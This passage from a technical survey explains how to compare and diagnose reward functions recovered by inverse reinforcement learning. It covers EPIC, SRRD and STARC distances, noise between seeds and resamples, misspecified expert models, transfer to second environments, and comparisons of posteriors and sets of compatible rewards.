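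Some of the rewards were specified by hand. The others were recovered with Ziebart's maximum entropy method, AIRL, or Preferential-Trajectory IRL (PTIRL), which Santos and colleagues introduced in 2021. Four of the seven domains were simulated: a gridworld, Bouncing Balls, combat between drone swarms, and the strategy game StarCraft II. The other three used existing records of people playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations of robot manipulation, and hospital data from emergency and intensive care patients.

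The next table gives the percentage of rewards that the classifier assigned to the right agent, averaged here over the seven domains. The first column of figures uses the Pearson distance between raw rewards, without removing shaping.

| Rewards | Raw | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 63.9 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| AIRL | 71.3 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| PTIRL | 69.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
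| Hand-specified | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |

The comparison covered 28 settings, combining seven domains with four kinds of reward. SRRD, the distance designed for sparse samples, was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 settings, than DARD in 24 and than the raw distance in all 28. Seven settings used hand-specified rewards, so among the 21 with recovered rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in at least 15 and than DARD in at least 17.

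SRRD's advantage over EPIC varies a lot. Accuracy rose from 63.7% with EPIC to 78.3% with SRRD for PTIRL rewards in the drone domain, and from 57.5% to 70.0% for maximum entropy rewards in the gridworld. But the median gain over EPIC across the 21 settings with recovered rewards was only 1.7 percentage points, and EPIC was slightly ahead in two of those settings.

The classifier compared maximum entropy rewards only with other maximum entropy rewards, and AIRL rewards only with other AIRL rewards. This is probably easier than comparing rewards from different algorithms, because one algorithm with fixed settings is likely to shape all its rewards similarly. With AIRL rewards in the drone domain, the classifier identified the agent 90.1% of the time using the raw distance and 93.8% using the best of the other distances. Removing the shaping should matter more when two rewards come from algorithms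 that shape them differently, but this experiment didn't measure how much more.

In StarCraft II, the hand-specified reward was the game's own score, which is the same function for every agent, but the classifier still identified the agent 76.5% of the time with SRRD. The classifier probably relied on differences in the situations each agent got into. SRRD averages over the transitions in the sample, and agents who play differently produce different samples. Some of the accuracy on recovered rewards could have the same source. This does not matter for someone who only wants to identify players, but it makes the accuracy figures weaker evidence that SRRD measures differences between reward functions.

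Nyanhongo and colleagues observe that every distance tends to do better on AIRL rewards, and suggest that this is because AIRL is designed to limit unwanted shaping. If so, removing shaping should help less with AIRL rewards than with the others. But SRRD improves on the raw distance by nearly the same average amount for AIRL (5.9 points), PTIRL (6.0) and maximum entropy (6.4).

They also attribute SRRD's larger advantage on hand-specified rewards to the shaping they deliberately added to those rewards. But they describe adding it only for the gridworld, Bouncing Balls and the hospital data. On hand-specified rewards, SRRD beats EPIC by an average of 5.7 points in those three domains and 5.3 points in the other four. Some other property of the samples, such as how few transitions they share, may explain more of the result.

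### Different rewards from a single algorithm

The form of the reward can change what an analyst concludes, even when the algorithm and the demonstrations stay the same. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) used the maximum entropy method throughout and varied only how the reward depends on a state's features. They tried a linear reward, a neural network, and three rewards that fall with the squared distance between the state's features and a learned target point. One of these three measured distance in Euclidean space, and the other two measured it in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance from a point.

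The two hyperbolic rewards gave the smallest expected value differences, averaged over 16 repeats, on a 32 × 32 Objectworld grid with 50 objects. They also did best in four new layouts of the objects. The earlier Objectworld comparison had no such transfer test.

Rusu and colleagues then fitted the same forms of reward to real visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, using the same 18 trajectories for each. The more strongly curved hyperbolic reward, which has 15 parameters, predicted visitors' paths better than the neural network, which has 1,601, but the test set contained only four trajectories.

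The fitted rewards give different accounts of what the visitors wanted. In the hyperbolic ones, the value of being near one exhibit depends on how close another exhibit is, and two of the thirteen exhibits are involved in all the strongest interactions. The other rewards contain no such interactions. For the linear and Euclidean forms this is true by construction, because each is a sum of separate terms, one per feature:

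$$-\tfrac12\lVert\phi(s)-\theta\rVert^2 = -\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\phi_i(s)-\theta_i\big)^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the feature vector and $\theta$ the target point. The neural network could have represented interactions but didn't. Someone who fitted only a linear reward would never have found out whether the visitors treated the exhibits independently. These comparisons judge the rewards by policies and predicted paths, so they establish that the accounts differ without putting a number on the difference.

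Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, use EPIC during training instead of for evaluation. They start with demonstrations from two experts who weigh two goals differently, for example speed and energy efficiency in driving, and want policies for all the compromises in between. They first run AIRL separately on each expert's data. Then they train new rewards $\tilde r$ on data from the resulting policies, with a penalty that keeps each new reward at chosen distances from the two previous ones:

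$$\beta\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\epsilon_j - D_{\text{EPIC}}(\tilde r, \tilde r_j)\big)^2 .$$

Here $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ are the previous rewards, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the target distances, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One target is a small constant, so that the new reward stays near one of the previous rewards. The other is the distance between $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ minus that constant, the smallest value the triangle inequality allows. Repeating the procedure fills in the range between the two experts.

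A new reward can't meet these targets exactly unless it is equivalent to one of the old ones. In the chain, (0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are at distance 0.707, and (0, 0, 1) is directly between them. Its distances from the two are 0.259 and 0.5, which add up to 0.759. The angles add up (30° and 60° make 90°), but EPIC distances correspond to straight lines through the sphere of standardised rewards, so going through a third point on its surface is always longer. This shouldn't matter much in practice because the penalty only discourages deviations from the targets, but targets based on angles could be met exactly.

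Kim and colleagues compare their method with others by the policies each produces. Their main score is the hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies achieves better compromises between the goals. In a simulated car task, their method scored 5.37, against 5.01 for AIRL and 6.06 for a reference set produced with access to the true rewards. In a swimming task, the corresponding scores were 4.56, 3.83 and 5.60. They keep the target distances small because of EPIC's regret bound, so the results give some indirect support to using EPIC as a guide within one family of rewards.

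## Finding out why two recovered rewards differ

Two runs of one algorithm can return rewards that differ almost as much as the rewards of two different algorithms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) recovers rewards from the behaviour of 52 people with two variants of AIRL. The two variants' rewards have a correlation of 0.784 with one random seed and 0.764 with another. But when the seed changes, the rewards from one variant, SC-AIRL, have a correlation of only 0.798 with each other. The corresponding Pearson distances are 0.33 and 0.34 between the variants and 0.32 within SC-AIRL. Most of the distance between the variants is probably noise from the seeds, though someone who saw only the 0.33 might attribute it to the variants' design.

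The predictions were much steadier than the rewards, so stable predictions are not evidence of a stable reward. Across three seeds, the share of choices that matched the model's top prediction changed by at most 0.005 for each version of SC-AIRL.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose we run algorithms A and B several times each, with a new seed and a new resample of the demonstrations every time. Under EPIC or a Euclidean STARC distance, each run gives a standardised reward of length 1, and the distance between two runs is half the length of the straight line between them. Squared distances then split neatly:

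$$\Delta^2 = \overline{D_{AB}^2} - \tfrac12\,\overline{D_{AA}^2} - \tfrac12\,\overline{D_{BB}^2}.$$

The bars are averages over pairs of independent runs, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two algorithms' average standardised rewards. If the other AIRL variant varies as much between seeds as SC-AIRL does, $\Delta$ is about 0.08 for the first seed and 0.13 for the second, well below the raw distances of 0.33 and 0.34.

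The three-state chain illustrates how much noise to expect from the demonstrations alone. Suppose we observe the expert's choices 200 times in each state and recover a maximum entropy reward that may depend on the action. To a first approximation, the rewards from two independent batches of this size differ by a STARC distance of 0.067. With 2,000 choices per state, the distance is 0.021. Replacing the maximum entropy model of the expert with the Boltzmann-rational one moves the reward by 0.019, so with 200 choices per state, changing the model has a much smaller effect than the noise.

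We can still detect such a small effect by running both algorithms on the same resample, because they then share most of the noise. Suppose the expert goes left once instead of twice in 20 visits to state 2. This moves the maximum entropy reward by 0.068, but its distance from the Boltzmann-rational reward for the same data only changes from 0.019 to 0.020. Shared resamples let us check whether the difference between two algorithms is consistent, but a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. We use independent resamples to check whether it is large compared with our uncertainty about the reward.

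### A procedure for reading the matrix

1. Run each algorithm with several seeds on the original demonstrations, then on several resamples. Resample whole trajectories, since the steps within a trajectory depend on each other.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of runs, using one coverage distribution for all of them, and sort the rows and columns by algorithm. The blocks on the diagonal then contain distances within an algorithm, and the other blocks contain distances between algorithms.
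3. Add two kinds of reference reward. A shaped copy of a recovered reward gives the smallest distance the estimator can detect, and random rewards give the distance to expect between unrelated ones.
4. Compute $\Delta$ for each pair of algorithms. If it is close to zero, the data don't show that the two algorithms differ.
5. If it isn't, look at the pattern. When one algorithm is far from all the others, start with that algorithm's optimisation and settings. When the algorithms fall into groups, list the assumptions that each group shares.

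The random rewards are worth the small extra effort because their distance depends on the task and isn't always the theoretical 0.707. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies methods that revise a reward over several rounds, measured an EPIC distance of 0.65 between random rewards and the reference reward on ten robot manipulation tasks, and 0.74 on four simulated locomotion and reaching tasks. Its confidence bands were computed by resampling seeds on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't include variation across tasks. Similarly, if we change only the seeds and keep the same demonstrations, the spread leaves out the noise in the data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* repeated data collection as well as reward learning and evaluation, five times each.

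Each of the four main causes of a real difference has its own check.

| Cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More demonstrations | The distance shrinks, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number |
| Failed optimisation | New seeds on the same demonstrations | Runs differ, and some fit the demonstrations worse than others |
| Wrong model of the expert | A changed expert model | The reward moves by more than the noise, however much data there is |
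| Real ambiguity | Demonstrations from a second environment | Rewards that fitted the first environment equally well make different predictions in the second |

More than one cause can be present, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest check, which is usually new seeds.

### Failed runs and small samples

Two seeds can recover different rewards even when both runs are perfectly optimised, because the demonstrations may fit many rewards equally well. Canonicalising removes the part of the difference that is due to shaping. To explain the rest, we can compare the likelihood each run assigns to the demonstrations. If one run's likelihood is clearly lower, its optimisation failed. If the likelihoods are equal and the canonical rewards still differ, the data don't determine the reward, and running the optimiser for longer won't help.

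Retraining with new seeds can't reveal a fault that every run shares. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained rewards from preferences between trajectories in a 10 × 10 grid. Their EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 time steps. Rewards trained for too long from ten different seeds might agree with each other and all be worse than an earlier version. Saving the reward at several points in training and measuring the distances between these versions would at least show whether it has stopped changing.

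If we can't collect more demonstrations, we can run each algorithm on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones. If sampling noise is the cause, the distance between the recovered rewards should fall by about half between the quarter sample and the full set. In experiments by Sanghvi and colleagues, different methods converged as the data grew. If the distance levels off above zero, the remaining difference has another cause.

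### How far a slightly wrong expert model can move the reward

The expert model includes how the expert chooses actions, its discount factor and the dynamics it faces. Skalse and Abate studied what happens when one of these is wrong but the algorithm has unlimited data and fits the observed policy perfectly.

They also show that if the algorithm and the expert use different discount factors, the STARC distance between the recovered and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, even if the two discount factors are almost equal. A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. The result applies to any expert model that ignores potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. The only condition on the environment is that actions make some difference to where the agent goes.

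We can see how this happens by supposing that the chain's expert follows the maximum entropy model with $\gamma=0.5$, while the analyst assumes 0.51. One reward that fits the expert's behaviour exactly under the analyst's assumption is

$$R(s,a,s') = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - 0.51\,V(s'),$$

with $V=(0,0,1000)$. The two terms in $V$ are shaping if the discount factor is 0.51. But the true discount factor is 0.5, so the terms don't quite cancel, and they leave a penalty of $0.01\times1000=10$ for every move into state 3. An agent that optimises this reward with the true discount factor avoids state 3. Other rewards that fit the same behaviour do much better.

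| Recovered reward | Assumed discount factor | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | Any | 0 |
| State-only maximum entropy | 0.9 | 0.055 |
| $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with the large potential in state 3 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The large error requires a large potential, which must grow as the error in the discount factor shrinks. Few algorithms would return such a reward unless something favoured it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all rewards, but it doesn't show that typical errors are large. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests that restricting the set of rewards may avoid the problem, but only if the set still contains the true reward. In practice, one can rerun the algorithm with several plausible discount factors and measure how much the recovered reward changes.

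Errors in the dynamics have the same worst case, for a similar reason. If the model is unaffected by next-state redistribution, even a tiny error in the transition probabilities rules out any guarantee below 0.5. This is because a redistribution that cancels under the assumed probabilities leaves a remainder under the true ones, and that remainder can be arbitrarily large.

A third negative result concerns small errors in the observed policy. Any expert model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can produce nearly identical policies from rewards that are almost any STARC distance apart. In the chain, a maximum entropy expert with the state-only reward (0, 0, 0.01) goes right from state 2 with probability 0.5017, compared with 0.4983 for one with the opposite reward. An observer would need about 90,000 visits to state 2 for the gap between these probabilities to reach twice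 the standard error of the observed frequency. Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't help, because shaping can account for nearly all of that size.

The temperature, which sets how random the expert's choices are, is an exception. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, assuming the wrong temperature changes the scale of the recovered reward but leaves its STARC distance from the true reward at zero. An analyst can therefore skip tuning the temperature, provided that the rest of the model is right and the reward class is flexible enough.

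"Quantifying the Sensitivity" gives an exact condition for tolerating errors in the choice rule. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum entropy model keeps the error in the recovered reward within $\epsilon$ if and only if the real expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The optimal-expert model cannot guarantee a small error even when it is correct, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still be far apart.

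In the chain, the recovered reward depends on the assumed choice rule even when the behaviour stays the same. The Boltzmann-rational reward is at a STARC distance of 0.019 from the state-only maximum entropy reward. The maximum-margin rewards (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which assume an optimal expert, are at distances of 0.038 and 0.128 from it. The likelihood of the demonstrations isn't always enough to identify the right model. Here the maximum entropy and Boltzmann-rational models both reproduce the expert's choices exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough either to learn an agent's reward and its decision rule together from one data set. Changing the expert model therefore shows how much the result depends on it, but choosing a model requires other evidence about the expert.

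### Trying a second environment

AIRL's reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and the state-only maximum entropy reward predict the same behaviour in the original chain, so no number of demonstrations there can distinguish them. If we swap the controls, the expert should choose "left" in state 2 with probability 0.9 under the state-only reward but 0.1 under AIRL's. A single observed choice in state 2 then changes the odds between the two rewards by a factor of nine.

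Some second environments are less informative. Given the expert's exact policies, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the only shaping they share is a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition isn't enough when the policies are estimated from demonstrations.

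Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, with $\gamma=0.9$. The expert gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts in state 1. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$. The expert's actions don't affect the next state in the first environment and barely affect it in the second, so its behaviour is almost random in both. The opposite reward, −1 in state 1, therefore explains the demonstrations nearly as well as the true one, even though the formal condition holds for every positive $\beta$.

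The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where one action keeps the agent in state 0 and every other action moves it to state 1 permanently. (The paper's text assigns this action to state 1, but its results match only the version described here.) An agent with the opposite reward mostly stays in state 0, and its average loss under the true reward is 4.81. The best achievable value, including the entropy bonus, is about 16.2. All of the loss comes from episodes that start in state 0.

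Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. In each environment, the shaping terms form a flat subspace in the space of rewards. Two such subspaces have a series of angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. If the second-smallest angle $\theta_2$ is also zero, the environments share another ambiguity. If it is positive but small, they almost share another ambiguity, and small errors in the demonstrations can hide the difference.

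Suppose that in both environments the expert's behaviour is within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal for the recovered reward. The loss from using that reward under any other dynamics is then at most

$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. For an expert with an ordinary entropy bonus, the constants can make the bound grow exponentially with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. It is therefore more useful for choosing between environments than for predicting the loss.

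In the chain, the principal angles between the original environment and the one with swapped controls are 0°, 38° and 60°. The second angle is well above zero, so demonstrations from both environments determine the reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward is not very sensitive to noise. If the largest angle is small, a reward from one environment transfers to the other with little loss. At 60°, good transfer is not guaranteed, and AIRL's reward does fail after the swap.

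Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. As the winds got stronger, the second principal angle grew and the reward recovered from both experts got closer to the true one. The recovered reward also transferred better to two other grids, one with a south wind and one with no wind but reassigned actions. The tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, far more than most applications have.

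When demonstrations are hard to collect, choosing the environments carefully helps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper's bound on the loss in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from features of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more data from those environments doesn't reduce it.

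The table shows some of their results for randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from one member of that set. The figures are each method's worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. All pairs of environments in an "evenly different" set differ by about the same amount. An "unevenly different" set contains some environments that are nearly redundant and others that are isolated.

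| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, inverse reinforcement learning | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments matters more than choosing them carefully, unless some of them are redundant. Recovered rewards did better in new environments than a direct copy of the expert's policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With demonstrations from one environment, they did worse than the copy, even though better transfer is the usual argument for recovering a reward. These experiments used small environments with known dynamics and an expert that matched the assumed model.

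The best environment for a demonstration may be one where the expert can't succeed. From a set of 100 mazes, the active method often chose ones with all the goals walled off. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that the states it can reach all have the same reward.

### Comparing posterior distributions

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a distribution over rewards. Comparing its mean with another algorithm's reward can mislead, because samples with larger scales dominate the mean. For example, the mean of (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) is (−0.5, 0, 1), at an EPIC distance of 0.166 from (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the second reward by 10 doesn't change its optimal policies, but the mean becomes (−5, 0, 5.5) and the distance rises to 0.246. Shaping can also distort the mean if the distance doesn't remove all of it.

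We can avoid this by canonicalising each sample and dividing it by its size before averaging. The two rewards then have equal influence whatever their scales, and the average is a distance of 0.131 from each. Even then, the average may not represent the posterior well. If half the samples are (1, 0, 0) and half are (0, 0, 1), the average ranks states 1 and 3 equally and state 2 below both, an ordering that appears in none of the samples.

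It is better to compare the samples themselves, using the formula for $\Delta$ with posterior samples in place of runs. In the earlier posterior for the chain, (−1, −1, 1) had probability 66%, (−1, 0, 1) had 32% and (0, 0, 1) had 2%. The root-mean-square EPIC distance between two independent samples from this posterior is 0.171. Between the maximum entropy reward and a sample it is 0.166, so the maximum entropy reward is no further from the samples than they are from each other. After we subtract the posterior's spread, a difference of 0.114 remains.

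For a particular decision, we can also count the samples under which each option is better. When an agent chooses between state 2 and a gamble with a 35% chance of state 3, state 2 is better under 32% of the samples from this posterior and the gamble is better under 68%. These percentages are usually easier to interpret than a distance.

The spread of the posterior samples reflects only the uncertainty that the model includes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the transition probabilities as fixed in its main method and discusses inferring them in an appendix. If the fixed probabilities are wrong, the posterior can be narrow but wrong. The sampling algorithm may also not have converged, so its samples need the same check with new seeds as any other recovered reward.

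### Comparing whole sets of compatible rewards

Some methods return the whole set of compatible rewards instead of choosing one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two such sets, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, with the Hausdorff distance:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\hat{\mathcal{R}}) = \max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

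For each reward in one set, we find the distance $d$ to the nearest reward in the other set, and we take the largest of these distances. We then do the same in the opposite direction and keep the larger of the two results. Any suitable distance between individual rewards can serve as $d$, including EPIC. Metelli and colleagues mostly use the largest difference in any single entry.

The two directions are worth reporting separately. In the chain, the state-only rewards compatible with an optimal expert have rescaled values for state 2 between −1 and 1, while the maximum entropy model allows only 0.39. The EPIC distance from the maximum entropy reward to the larger set is 0, because the set contains that reward. In the other direction, the distance is 0.444, which is how far the furthest reward in the set is from the maximum entropy reward. The two models therefore don't contradict each other,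 but the maximum entropy model narrows down the reward much further. If both distances were large, each model would allow rewards that the other excluded.

Set distances also separate the effect of a selection rule from the effect of the evidence. The maximum-margin rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) are 0.259 apart, but they come from the same set, so the distance between their sets is zero. They differ only because of the penalty the analyst chose.

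For an optimal expert and a fixed number of steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that the set changes smoothly with the problem if rewards may depend on the state, the action and the time step. They limit rewards to between −1 and 1 and bound the Hausdorff distance by $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. For each state, action and time step, they add the error in the transition probabilities to a term that is 1 if only one of the two experts ever takes that action and 0 otherwise, then multiply the sum by the number of steps remaining. The largest result is $\rho$. With ten steps, a total error of 0.01 in the probabilities and no error in the policy, the bound is 0.18.

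Common restrictions on the reward remove this smoothness. Suppose an expert chooses an action that leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half, and the alternative leads there with probability exactly one half. A reward of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one explains the choice. If we estimate the first probability as slightly below one half, a state-only reward must make the "bad" state at least as valuable as the "good" one. The nearest compatible reward gives 0 in both states, so the set distance is at least 1, however small the estimation error. Requiring the reward to be the same at every time step can cause a jump of at least 0.25, and requiring a minimum margin can leave no compatible rewards at all. When two algorithms use restricted rewards and estimated dynamics, it helps to change the dynamics slightly and rerun both before attributing the difference to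 either algorithm.

The smoothness result is compatible with the finding that a tiny error in the dynamics can ruin a recovered reward, because the two results measure different things. Metelli and colleagues show that a reward in one set has a numerically close neighbour in the other. But STARC ignores shaping and scale, so two numerically close rewards can be far apart under STARC if both consist almost entirely of shaping. An algorithm may also choose a reward far from that close neighbour. Metelli and colleagues leave open how guarantees for a whole set relate to a single reward selected by maximum margin or maximum entropy.

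Estimating the set takes a lot of data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and dynamics that vary over time, the number of samples needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is at least proportional to

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\tfrac1\delta + S\Big),$$

and sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

If the set is still large after all the checks, someone who needs a single reward must decide how to choose one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the average of the compatible rewards and derives formulas for three expert models. This average depends only on the expert's policy and the states it visits, so it reveals little about which states the expert wants to reach. For example, it would be the same for an expert that presses "right" in the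 original chain, and so heads for state 3, as for one that presses "right" just as often after the controls are swapped, and so heads for state 1.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the answer with the best worst-case result across the rewards compatible with the data. This is safer when a mistake would do serious harm, but a very unlikely reward can determine the answer if the data don't rule it out.

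### Whether the largest cluster is right

Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger clusters of recovered rewards are more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong and two methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But inverse reinforcement learning algorithms often share an expert model, a reward class and a set of demonstrations, so their mistakes are seldom independent.

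A counterexample is the earlier chain expert that has the true reward (0, 0, 1) but acts at random 30% of the time. For each state-only reward recovered from its behaviour, the table gives the rescaled value of state 2, which should be 0, and the EPIC distance from the true reward.

| Algorithm | Value of state 2 | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Nested fixed point | 0.38 | 0.19 |
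| Boltzmann-rational | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Maximum margin, strong penalty | 0 | 0 |

The first three rewards are within 0.03 of each other, and all three are wrong. The algorithms that recovered them rely on the same false assumption, that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The nested fixed point algorithm adds no evidence because it solves the same problem as maximum causal entropy. The maximum-margin reward is not close to the other three and is exactly right, though partly by luck. A medium penalty would have given (−1, 0, 1), at a distance of 0.259 from the true reward.

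Adding more algorithms of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Suppose a shared assumption has a 30% chance of being false, and the algorithms all agree whether or not it is true. After ten of them agree, the chance that they are all wrong is still 30%.

The experiments by Gleave and colleagues are consistent with their suggestion but test it only weakly. In PointMaze, the regression and preference rewards would have formed the largest cluster, and both were close to the true reward. But both methods had learned from labels derived from the true reward, so they agreed because they shared a source that happened to be accurate.

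It is fairer to count distinct assumptions. Agreement between a maximum-margin method and a maximum entropy method is stronger evidence than agreement between two maximum entropy methods, and agreement between rewards from different experts or different environments is stronger still. We can also test the clustering rule by choosing a known reward, simulating experts that make plausible mistakes in the environment of interest, and running every algorithm on their demonstrations. If the largest cluster often excludes the known reward, cluster size is poor evidence for the real data too.

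Clusters can save work even when their size isn't evidence of correctness. Gleave and colleagues point out that their regret bound might let us examine one reward in a cluster closely and extend some of the conclusions to the others. If that reward is wrong in a way that matters, the rewards close to it probably are too.
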